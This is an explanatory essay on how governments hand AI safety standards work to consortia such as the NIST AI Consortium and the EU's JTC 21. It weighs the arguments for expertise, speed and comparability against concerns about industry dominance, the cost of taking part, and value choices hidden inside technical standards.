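# Standards consortia and government AI safety mandates: effectiveness, voluntary compliance and industry influence

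## How a government gives a safety mandate to a standards consortium

A standards consortium is a group of organisations that work together on shared technical methods, such as ways of testing a product or recording how it was built. Governments that want safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to such groups because most of the people who build and test advanced AI systems work outside government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, founded the main American example in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. Its members include AI developers, banks, universities and advocacy groups. No law requires them to join or to follow the consortium's advice.

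People disagree about whether a standards consortium can carry out a government mandate, which is a task assigned by a law, an executive order or an official request. Supporters point to the expertise a consortium brings together. Critics expect companies to shape the standards to suit their own interests. Others would accept the companies' help but want legal authority behind the standards. Much of the argument depends on who received the mandate, what the members signed, and which body issues the final text.

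### Standards, guidelines and regulations

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods that a product or practice can be checked against. A guideline is published advice that sets no checkable requirement. For example, an agency's advice to AI developers to describe their training data carefully is a guideline, but a committee's list of a dozen facts that every developer shall record about the data is a standard, because an outsider can check the record for missing facts. By convention, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

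A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes under a law and can enforce with penalties. Standards are formally optional, but they become enforceable when a regulator or a customer's contract refers to them, which is why companies will spend years arguing over their wording.

Much of what NIST publishes on AI is voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework describes how organisations can identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, but does not require them to do so. The draft practices for automated evaluation of AI models, on which NIST (2026) took public comments until 31 March 2026, are also voluntary.

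Standards bodies usually adopt their texts by consensus, which means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after the participants have considered objections. The US government sets out its criteria for a proper process in Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Walls & Ceilings, a construction trade magazine, quotes the circular's passage on due process, which calls for adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to the other participants' objections and "a fair and impartial process for resolving conflicting views". Typically a committee circulates a draft, participants send in objections, and the committee either changes the text or explains why it will not. Then the members vote, and a participant who thinks the committee broke its own procedure can appeal. A determined minority can delay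 a standard under these rules but cannot veto it.

### Who writes standards

In a research consortium run by a government agency, the agency chooses the topics, signs an agreement with each member and publishes results. Members contribute staff, data and equipment. The NIST consortium is an example.

Accredited standards bodies are private organisations. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), itself a private non-profit, accredits them after checking their procedures. The federal Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 defines a standards development organisation as one whose procedures provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a dispute over this definition in an antitrust case that the security-testing firm NSS Labs brought against the Anti-Malware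 Testing Standards Organization. Symantec, a principal member of the organisation, argued that the 2004 act shields standards bodies from "per se" liability, under which a court treats an agreement between competitors as unlawful without weighing its effects. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened and urged the court not to dismiss the claim, because whether the organisation met the definition was still an open question of fact.

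A self-regulatory organisation goes further than either of these. It is a private, industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and enforces them, often under a government agency's oversight. A well-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI has no equivalent yet, but Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the head of the new federal AI task force, could let AI companies set up such a body to handle safety and security standards.

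US policy has favoured private standards bodies since 1995. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of that year and Circular A-119 instruct federal agencies to consider voluntary consensus standards from private bodies instead of standards that only the government uses. OMB (2016) revised the circular, effective 27 January 2016, for the first time since 1998. According to ANSI's account, published in Design World, OMB took up many of the points ANSI raised during the review.

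The preference has conditions. According to ASTM International, a large private standards body, agencies should ask whether the process behind a standard was open, balanced and driven by consensus. They should also ask whether the text is technically good and up to date. An agency can choose a government-unique standard if it documents the exception, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks federal regulation. These duties all fall on agencies. Neither the act nor the circular requires a private company to follow a standard merely because a private body has published it.

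The European Commission begins by formally asking the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the technical detail for a law. For the EU's AI Act, their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The organisations can decline such a request, and companies can meet the law by other means, although following the finished standard brings a legal advantage.

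### The NIST consortium

A preference for private standards is of little use when the methods they depend on do not exist yet. NIST believed this was the case in AI safety in 2023, and it set up the consortium to help build what it called "a new measurement science". NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, appeared on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices (88 FR 75276).

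In the notice, NIST gave the consortium nine tasks. Several concern testing: benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, test environments, and methods for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). Others cover secure development of generative AI, authentication of digital content, workforce skills, how people make sense of AI, and the dependencies between the firms that build and deploy a system. The first task is to develop guidelines, tools and best practices that "facilitate the evolution of industry standards", but NIST did not ask the consortium to issue standards itself.

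The consortium was meant to support the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing office inside NIST. The Trump administration renamed that office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This name reflects President Trump's attempt to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described as a rebranding with a term that already had a technical meaning. NIST now uses the term for the consortium too, inviting applicants to help build a measurement science "for super intelligence".

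#### Joining

Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models can apply, but individuals cannot. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026). It screens all applicants and selects among those with complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. The founding notice set no quota for companies, universities or civil society.

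In its call for members, NIST (2023) asked for letters by 2 December 2023, but it accepted them until 15 January 2024, and more than 600 organisations wrote in. The consortium had over 200 members by 8 February 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and NIST kept admitting organisations from those that had written in. By June 2025 it was taking no new letters, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). In March 2026 NIST said that more than 290 organisations were under the consortium's agreement.

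In the second Federal Register notice, 91 FR 32007 of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) changed the consortium's name, revised its research scope and reopened it to applicants. NIST would likely review new letters twice a year. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

The public list has since shrunk from 290 entries to 190 as of 20 October 2026, a few of them for different parts of the same university. NIST has not explained the drop. Probably some members had not signed the amendment, but the list does not show whether this was from reluctance or slow paperwork. The membership is still varied. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as JPMorgan Chase, Lockheed Martin, the New York Public Library, Queer in AI and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. Some members write or support standards elsewhere,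 including the engineering body IEEE and the American arm of BSI, the British standards group.

#### What members sign

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with NIST. This is a standard American contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot pay its partner. Organisations legally barred from signing a CRADA may take part under a separate agreement if NIST allows it.

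NIST expects each member to bring technical expertise in at least one field from a list that has changed along with the consortium's purpose. In 2023 the list included data documentation, red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members may also provide models, data, project infrastructure or rooms for workshops. They agree to work with NIST staff and with one another under the terms of a contract, which must name every person who takes part, even those who help only informally or briefly. NIST does not promise to use what a member offers.

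The amended CRADA also restricts speech. Members may describe their role only in wording that NIST supplies, which includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no product. NIST tells them to make no further public statements about the consortium and warns that it will "take appropriate action" if they do. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance. One purpose is plainly to stop companies from advertising their membership as a seal of approval, but the rule is broad enough that a member unhappy with a task group's direction would have trouble saying so in public.

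It is unclear whether members pay a fee. NIST listed none in the founding notice and lists none on the current joining page, though it has stated fees for other consortia. NIST's *Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium* (2020) set a charge of at least $25,000 a year, or the equivalent in kind, for its consortium on flow cytometry, a technique for measuring cells. For a consortium on the 3D printing of buildings, NIST asked at least $10,000. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) describes membership of the AI consortium as free, but that is the site's own interpretation. The CRADA, whose template NIST gives to qualifying applicants, could still include a fee. Members certainly have to commit staff time, which is a greater burden for a small charity than for Microsoft.

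#### The task groups

Since the relaunch six task groups have carried the consortium's programme, and NIST expected their work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft group is to give people tools for deciding whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group supports a tool kit for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI.
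- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them by priority.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in large language models. Its aim is to make the models usable for intelligence analysis.
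- The AI Documentation Cards group prepares templates for describing datasets, models, whole systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, a revival from the consortium's first period, shares ways of measuring what AI can do in those two fields.

Only the TEVV group is named for a draft standard. The other groups are meant to produce methods, templates and shared knowledge that a standard might later draw on. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the 2026 notice, NIST would form separate groups for research that touches national security and would alone decide who may join them.

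### Zero drafts

NIST launched its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to turn research into standards faster. NIST defines a zero draft as a preliminary draft of a standard, as thorough as possible, that outside stakeholders help to shape. NIST first releases a concept paper proposing a direction for the standard, then collects comments, writes an initial draft, revises it after further rounds of comment, and submits the result to a private standards body as a proposal (ANSI, 2025). Without a zero draft, the body's committee would ordinarily start from a blank page or from one member's text.

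NIST chose documentation and testing from four possible topics for the pilot. The documentation draft came first. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) wrote the initial version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, and NIST accepted comments on it until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST says the draft's scope includes lists of fields that "should or could" appear in a model's or dataset's documentation. By the drafters' convention, those verbs mark recommendations, so such a text would give an auditor little to check unless the standards body turned some of the fields into requirements. For the testing draft, NIST plans a framework for approaching TEVV as a whole rather than focusing on particular test methods.

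A 2026 NIST slide lists the consortium as one of several sources of input for this work, alongside email comments, listening sessions organised by outside groups, and a working group on AI standards coordination. A company or a member of the public can therefore comment on a zero draft without signing a CRADA.

NIST does not control the outcome either. The private body receives the text "for their consideration as a proposal", according to a NIST bulletin, and can rewrite it, narrow it or decline to take it up. The hand-over is also a matter of legitimacy, because A-119 requires a voluntary consensus standard to have a vote, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and NIST's founding notice described none of these within the consortium. The work may not be fully open, either. NIST promised in 2023 that it would be "open and transparent", but the current joining page omits those words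 and says NIST will give members the full list of activities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings.

### Whom the mandate binds

The first mandate came from Executive Order 14110, an instruction to the executive branch that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It assigned standards work to NIST and other federal agencies. The order called on NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework and to provide guidance on authenticating content, among other things, according to *NIST Seeks Collaborators for Consortium Supporting Artificial Intelligence Safety* on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers.

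The founding notice fits this reading. NIST called the order's priorities "directive of NIST's work" and said it wanted the consortium's resources to meet the order's requirements. NIST also wrote that the consortium "will be responsible for" the nine tasks, which points the other way, but it set no deadlines or penalties for failure and referred members to the CRADA for the terms of their cooperation. If the guidance had been late or weak, NIST would have had to answer to the White House, while members such as OpenAI or Cornell University would not.

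The sources of authority have since changed, but they are still addressed to federal agencies. In its 2026 notice, NIST relied on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, and America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It described its use of the consortium as "mandated" by the plan. That is a strong word, since NIST's own slides two months earlier had described the plan's contents as "recommended" federal policy actions. Under either description, the plan gives the consortium's members no orders.

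Officials and companies most often call this arrangement "voluntary", which can refer to joining, contributing or complying, and how far the word applies differs for each. Joining is voluntary because no developer needs to belong in order to sell or release a model. Once an organisation signs, it is contractually obliged to contribute, but the obligation is loose. NIST asks for expertise in "one or more" fields, which a member could satisfy by occasionally putting an expert on a call. Membership alone does not give the government access to a company's unreleased models. CAISI obtains that access through separate memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

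Compliance is voluntary for both members and outsiders. NIST's founding notice does not require members to adopt the guidelines they help write, so a company can join the testing group, improve the draft and still test its own models however it likes. A company that never joined can also follow the draft in full. The freedom not to comply is the easiest kind for a government to remove, because a regulator or procurement office can require a standard that private parties wrote on the understanding that it would be voluntary.

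## The case for using a consortium

Supporters of the NIST consortium see its lack of legal force as a strength. They argue that a government needs help from the people who build and study AI systems to get good safety tests, and that these people will help more freely while the tests are not law. NIST makes much of this case when it recruits members, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) repeats it. Members gave their own reasons for joining in short statements, which NIST published as *AISIC Member Perspectives*. Most of these statements just praise the consortium on its launch, but a few contain an argument. A vice president of the University of Notre Dame, for example, described managing AI risks as a challenge that "neither technologists nor government agencies can tackle alone".

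Senior officials in the Trump administration generally prefer working with AI companies to regulating them. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). By September 2026, some of the companies were asking for regulation themselves. Vance said this felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", though he also wanted to "regulate smartly" (Prokerala, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). Two weeks later, he praised the administration's cooperative approach at a White House event (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

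At that event six companies signed a one-page voluntary pact on internal controls and outside evaluation. President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, called the pact only "a start". The pact shows that officials like voluntary cooperation, but not why they would need a consortium, since no university or advocacy group signed it. Supporters of a consortium rely on more specific arguments about expertise, breadth, speed, adoption and comparability.

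### Expertise

Writing a useful safety test requires knowing what a system can do and how it tends to fail. The companies that train the models have much of this knowledge because their staff test unreleased versions every day. NIST would struggle to hire enough of these staff, so supporters conclude that the agency needs an arrangement that companies will join voluntarily.

Imbue, which builds AI agents, promised the consortium its expertise on developing frontier models, and MLCommons pointed to the safety benchmarks it was already building with companies and academics. METR, Apollo Research and FAR AI, which evaluate advanced models but are not major developers of them, also joined. Their presence suggests that companies are not the only ones with testing skill, which is a reason to prefer a consortium to private talks with the largest labs.

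If the case for using a consortium is right, NIST's publications should contain methods or data that the agency could not have produced alone, and readers should be able to trace them to members. A long membership list is poor evidence of such contributions, because a company can join and still keep its best testing methods to itself, especially those that expose faults in its own products. Government access to unreleased models is also poor evidence, because it does not come from membership.

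### Breadth

AI systems affect many people whom neither NIST's scientists nor the developers know well. These people, or groups that represent them, can notice problems that engineers miss, and a problem is easier to fix in a draft than in a finished standard. An agency should therefore involve them early. The Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, wanted the consortium to consider those effects "from the earliest stages", and the Leadership Conference Education Fund saw the consortium as a chance to protect civil rights. NIST itself says AI standards need perspectives it has rarely found in standards committees.

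The documentation draft shows how this can work. After NIST published an outline in September 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged it to add clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities". NIST still left whole systems out of its July 2026 draft, saying that documentation practices for them are less mature.

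Both groups could have made these points without a consortium, since NIST takes comments from anyone. To credit the consortium, supporters would have to find changes that members first proposed and that open comment would probably not have produced. The companies should have disliked at least some of these changes, because otherwise the breadth of the membership made little difference to the text.

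### Speed

Developers release new models every few months. NIST can revise its guidelines by publishing a new version, whereas a US regulator normally has to propose a change, consider public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Supporters infer that guidelines can stay closer to current practice than regulations can.

So far the zero drafts project has not been especially quick. NIST took sixteen months to publish the first full draft, and the formal standards process comes after that. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) left open whether the project would speed up standards. Any speed advantage also shrinks once a private body adopts the text. NIST does not expect to maintain the documentation draft after handing it over, so later revisions will need the agreement of an international committee.

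Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, proposed a partial remedy. They built software that compares the documentation template with what developers publish, so the drafters can see what the template is missing. People would still have to review each change.

The useful measure of speed is the time from when a new risk appears to when a revised method that addresses it is in use. By this measure, a guideline that NIST could revise in a month but leaves unchanged for three years is slow. For the speed argument to hold, supporters must show that a consortium takes less time than a comparable regulation would, with no loss of quality.

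### Adoption

Engineers who helped write a standard already understand it. They have probably argued against requirements that would not work at their own company, and may have adapted its internal tools. Following the standard therefore takes them less time and effort than it takes outsiders, and ignoring it would be embarrassing. Companies care about such savings. Amironesei and Dunietz write that many stakeholders, especially in industry, told NIST that standard documentation would save time and effort for both its writers and readers.

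This argument is difficult to test because members differ from non-members before they join. A company that already documents its models carefully is more likely both to join the consortium and to follow its advice. The best evidence would be that members adopt new practices more often than similar non-members do. Those practices should also take money or effort to adopt. If a standard only describes what the companies that wrote it already do, they will all comply without changing anything.

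### Comparability

Suppose two companies test their models on the same hacking task, and each model succeeds in 20% of attempts. The first company allows one attempt per test and reports a success rate of 20%. The second allows ten attempts and counts the test as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the second company will report a rate of about 89%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Someone who saw only the two figures would think the second model far more dangerous.

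A common method would remove this difference. A single company cannot impose one on its rivals, but a consortium lets companies agree on one. BSA, a software trade group, joined in support of "interoperable techniques and metrics", and Google's president of global affairs hoped to align practices around the world. If several countries accepted the same method, a company would not have to repeat its tests in each of them.

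For this to work, independent laboratories that apply the method to the same model must get roughly the same result, and companies in different countries must publish results that use it. Shared vocabulary is not enough. NIST's planned testing draft leaves out specific test methods, so two companies could both follow it and still disagree about how many attempts to allow.

### How a template reaches a company

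The consortium's influence on a company is easiest to trace in documentation. Developers often publish a model card with a model. According to *AI System Disclosures*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, these cards describe the model's intended uses, its measured performance and the data behind it. But the cards vary a great deal, so a hospital choosing between two models may find detailed test results in one card and none in the other.

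The consortium's AI Documentation Cards group could take up this problem first. Its members know what developers can record and what users look for. If a hospital told the group that its staff cannot work out how most models were tested, the group might propose a field for test results.

NIST staff turn suggestions like this into the text of a standard. They decide what the document covers, define its terms and mark each field as required, recommended or optional. They set the direction in the *Extended Outline* (2025) and published the full draft the following July. It is unclear how much of the text came from the consortium, though Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe the outline as the consortium's work.

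The draft's basic template for models has eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is compulsory. NIST recommends the governance field and leaves the other six optional, including the evaluation field, where the hospital would look for test results. A developer could therefore conform without saying anything about testing. But if the developer does include test results, it must put them in the evaluation field, so readers know where to look.

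Anyone can also write a "profile", a version of the template for a particular use. A profile can make optional fields compulsory, but not the reverse. NIST's default profile for models recommends evaluation but doesn't require it. A group of hospitals could write a profile that requires evaluation for medical models, without waiting for NIST to change the basic template.

After revising the draft, NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. INCITS/AI would have to propose it to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, and SC 42 would have to accept it. This would give the text a formal consensus process and an international audience. NIST expects to be "just one voice among many" there, and the committee could make the evaluation field compulsory or remove it.

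Finally, a developer fills in the fields and says whether its card conforms to the basic template or to a particular profile. The hospital learns about the model only at this step, and it can check the developer's claim by comparing the card with the template.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz's data show much room for improvement. On 22 December 2025, Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models, held about 2.3 million models, and roughly a third of them had no card. They compared the existing cards with NIST's September 2025 outline. In samples of 16 and 92 cards, models whose cards shared more words with the outline tended to have more downloads, but the rank correlations were only 0.31 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the most popular models they found no relationship. This is weak evidence that better cards lead to more reuse, particularly because successful developers may have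 more time to write them.

"Information", "needed" and "optional" are among the most common words in the Hugging Face cards, probably because the site's template prints "More Information Needed" wherever a developer has left a field blank. Developers can evidently adopt a template without filling it in, so the number of companies using NIST's template would be a poor measure of whether they disclose more.

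### The reply to the charge of emptiness

Critics can reasonably question the value of a voluntary standard that a developer can ignore, or meet by doing little more than naming a model. Supporters reply that a binding rule would do more harm while the science of measuring AI risks is unsettled.

Supporters of using a consortium point out that regulators need some way to tell who has complied with a safety rule. If the rule requires a model to pass a test, somebody has to choose the test, and for many AI risks researchers do not yet agree on a good one. Companies would adjust their models to pass whichever test the law named, even if this did not make the models safer, and officials might mistake a pass for proof of safety. The government would have to change the law or regulation to replace the test, while a consortium could recommend a better one as soon as its members agreed on it. Supporters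 conclude that governments should let the methods mature before making them compulsory.

The documentation draft illustrates the difficulty. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. This excludes the separate filters that many developers use to block harmful output. NIST considered a wider definition but found no principled way to decide which components to include. A law requiring tests of the model alone would miss safeguards that affect what users see, while one covering the whole system would require documentation that has little research behind it. In a voluntary draft, NIST can publish the narrow definition, ask for objections and change it later.

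This is a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark or pass mark into law, but a much weaker one against duties that do not depend on a disputed test, such as publishing the results of whatever tests a company has run. It also justifies waiting only while the methods are getting better. Supporters should be able to point to tests that the consortium has improved or rejected, and to say how much agreement among researchers would be enough for a binding rule. NIST already asks whether a topic is "mature enough for standardization" before it starts a zero draft, but a test can be good enough for companies to try voluntarily long before it is good enough for deciding whether they may release a model.

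## The case that industry will dominate the result

Critics of standards consortia mostly accept that AI companies know things that governments need to learn. They object that the companies helping to choose a safety test will also have to pass it. They expect industry dominance, meaning that companies will shape the standard to serve their own interests rather than the purpose of the mandate.

Industry can dominate the result without lies or bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it easier for an industry to capture its regulators: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. The paper uses this argument against hasty AI legislation, so it applies to regulators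 as much as to consortia.

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who wins when private bodies write the rules. It covers the International Accounting Standards Board and the two bodies behind most international product standards, ISO and IEC, and draws on more than 200 interviews and a survey of more than 2,000 firms. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary in The Regulatory Review, describes this rule-making as a political process conducted in technical language. The winners tended to be those who learned of the agenda early and presented a united position. Büthe and Mattli compared American with European interests, not companies with charities, but a large company with staff on the committee has both advantages, and scattered charities usually have neither.

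Most of the evidence on AI comes from Europe, where the committee JTC 21 is writing standards for the AI Act. The most detailed criticism is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in the standards work, several of them anonymously. Their accounts are good evidence of how companies can gain influence, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

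### The cost of attending

Standards take years to write, and the people who write them usually cover their own costs. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. An official at the European Trade Union Confederation described attending the meetings and collecting her members' feedback as a full-time job.

Suppose each of the NIST consortium's six task groups takes four hours a week to follow, including calls and reading. Following all six would take 24 hours a week, or 0.6 of a 40-hour full-time post. That is 12% of total staff time at a charity with five full-time employees, but 0.012% at a company with 5,000.

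The charity would probably choose one group, which would take 2% of its staff time, and miss the other five. Nobody has excluded it, but the company's engineers will mostly fix the problems they know about, even if they work hard to improve the drafts. If the charity advises people who were wrongly refused loans by an automated system, those five groups may have no one who knows how such refusals happen. The charity can still respond when a draft comes out for public comment, but by then the drafters have settled its structure and will be reluctant to start again.

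Public money can reduce this gap. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, in reply to an inquiry that it gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI, and the Commission still listed the length and cost of the process among the main obstacles for such groups. NIST cannot pay its partners under a CRADA, so a charity in the American consortium must find the money elsewhere. That may be getting harder, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that funding cuts and empty seats on decision-making bodies may have "hollowed out" civil society.

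Large companies can also have several representatives in the same European standards body, because these bodies work through national delegations and a company with offices in several countries can join each one. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. The NIST consortium has no national delegations, but NIST hopes to send its zero drafts to an international committee that has them.

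### The agenda and the first draft

Drafting at JTC 21 often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it. If the committee builds on that text, anyone who wants a change has to argue for it, and any passage that nobody challenges stays. The company will then have to change least to comply, even if it shared the policy out of generosity and the policy was the best text on offer.

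A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, shows how much a starting text can matter. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version.

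But 42001 deals with organisations, whereas the AI Act deals with products. "Risk" in 42001 means risk to the organisation, and in the act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the 42001 definition, a company could weigh a lost sale against harm to a member of the public. Engineers who had used the international definition for years may not have intended this, and the same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition until the European work began.

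The argument over adopting ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The committee's experts found that the standard did not fit the European requirements well enough, and they agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The European Commission also ruled it unsuitable for this part of the act, partly because of how it defines risk. The companies did not get the whole standard adopted, but the committee still had to compare its own text with it.

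In the United States, NIST staff write the zero drafts, which makes it harder for a company to supply the starting text. Members have more opportunity to influence the agenda. One task group ranks the gaps in the science of evaluation by priority, and a low-ranked gap may go years without a draft.

### Dependence on company data

A committee that wants to limit how often a safety filter may fail needs to know how often filters fail now. Developers hold most of these figures in their test results and misuse records. Suppose their filters miss 2% of harmful requests from ordinary users but 15% from skilled attackers. They might share only the first figure, because details of the successful attacks could help other attackers. The committee would then write a reasonable standard for ordinary users but leave out skilled attackers, who are more dangerous.

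Scholars use "information capture" for a different problem, in which companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

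This is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm officials with studies through public comment, but it is less reassuring about a consortium. Tran and colleagues counted citations in written comments, so they could not detect figures that a company mentions in a meeting or keeps to itself. Their result is also consistent with companies relying on experience that outsiders cannot check.

### Blocking under consensus

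Consensus rules let a minority delay a standard, and delay hurts some members more than others. Developers can keep selling their products as before while there is no standard. Members who want stricter rules are usually in more of a hurry, so they have more reason to make concessions.

In a standard, the word "shall" marks a requirement. An expert who worked on both the European and international AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often kept the international texts to recommendations.

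A standard can lose all its requirements even if every company objects in good faith. Suppose a draft has ten requirements, and each would cause real difficulty for a different one of ten companies. If the committee drops every requirement that meets a determined objection, none will survive, although each company would have accepted the other nine.

Delays also create pressure to take shortcuts. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of its most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and said the working groups would still see each draft.

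Several of the key people involved opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Choosing people who are already active is a sensible way to finish quickly, but it also favours organisations that could afford to be active.

### What the standard leaves unmeasured

A standard can be precise and still miss the main danger. Committees prefer properties that different laboratories can measure consistently, and when they cannot agree on how to measure an outcome, they often standardise a process instead. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standardising processes tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. For example, a company could complete every step a standard lists for finding and reducing bias in a dataset and still sell a system that discriminates.

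Leaving out an unreliable measure is good scientific practice, and it was NIST's reason for omitting whole systems from its documentation draft. But a measure becomes reliable only after somebody has paid to develop it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to measure speed and accuracy, which their customers ask about, and weaker reasons to measure harm to people who never chose the product. A committee that standardises only the measures that are ready will tend to reproduce these priorities, even if every member judges each measure fairly.

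*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the consequences of choosing a particular metric can be harder to predict in AI than in other technical fields. It questions whether leaving this choice to standards bodies gives citizens enough legal protection.

### Technical choices and value choices

Some choices in a safety standard have answers that experts can check. Suppose a committee wants to know how often a chatbot gives useful help to someone trying to make a poison. If a laboratory makes 3,000 independent attempts to get such help and all fail, it can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A company's statistician and a campaigner should agree on this calculation.

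They may not agree on whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. The answer depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and how much the product benefits everyone else, and no experiment can settle how to weigh these. In practice the two kinds of choice are hard to separate. Even the 95% confidence level reflects a judgement about how much doubt to accept, and a committee that wanted 99% would need about 4,600 attempts.

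Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made this case about the European system in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), before JTC 21 had written any standards for the act. They wrote that even safety standards that seem technical involve value judgments about how much risk is acceptable. They expected the "real rule-making" to happen in the standards bodies, because companies would find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the law themselves. They also pointed out that consumer groups lacked the resources to take part properly and that the European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

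Critics object most to companies making the value choices, because technical expertise does not entitle them to do so. An engineer who built a model knows better than most people how to test it, but has no special right to decide how much danger strangers should accept. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, doubted that standards bodies had either the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Mistakes in value choices are also harder to notice than mistakes in test design. Another laboratory may expose a badly designed test by getting a different result, but if the threshold is too lenient, every laboratory will get the same result and the test will appear to work.

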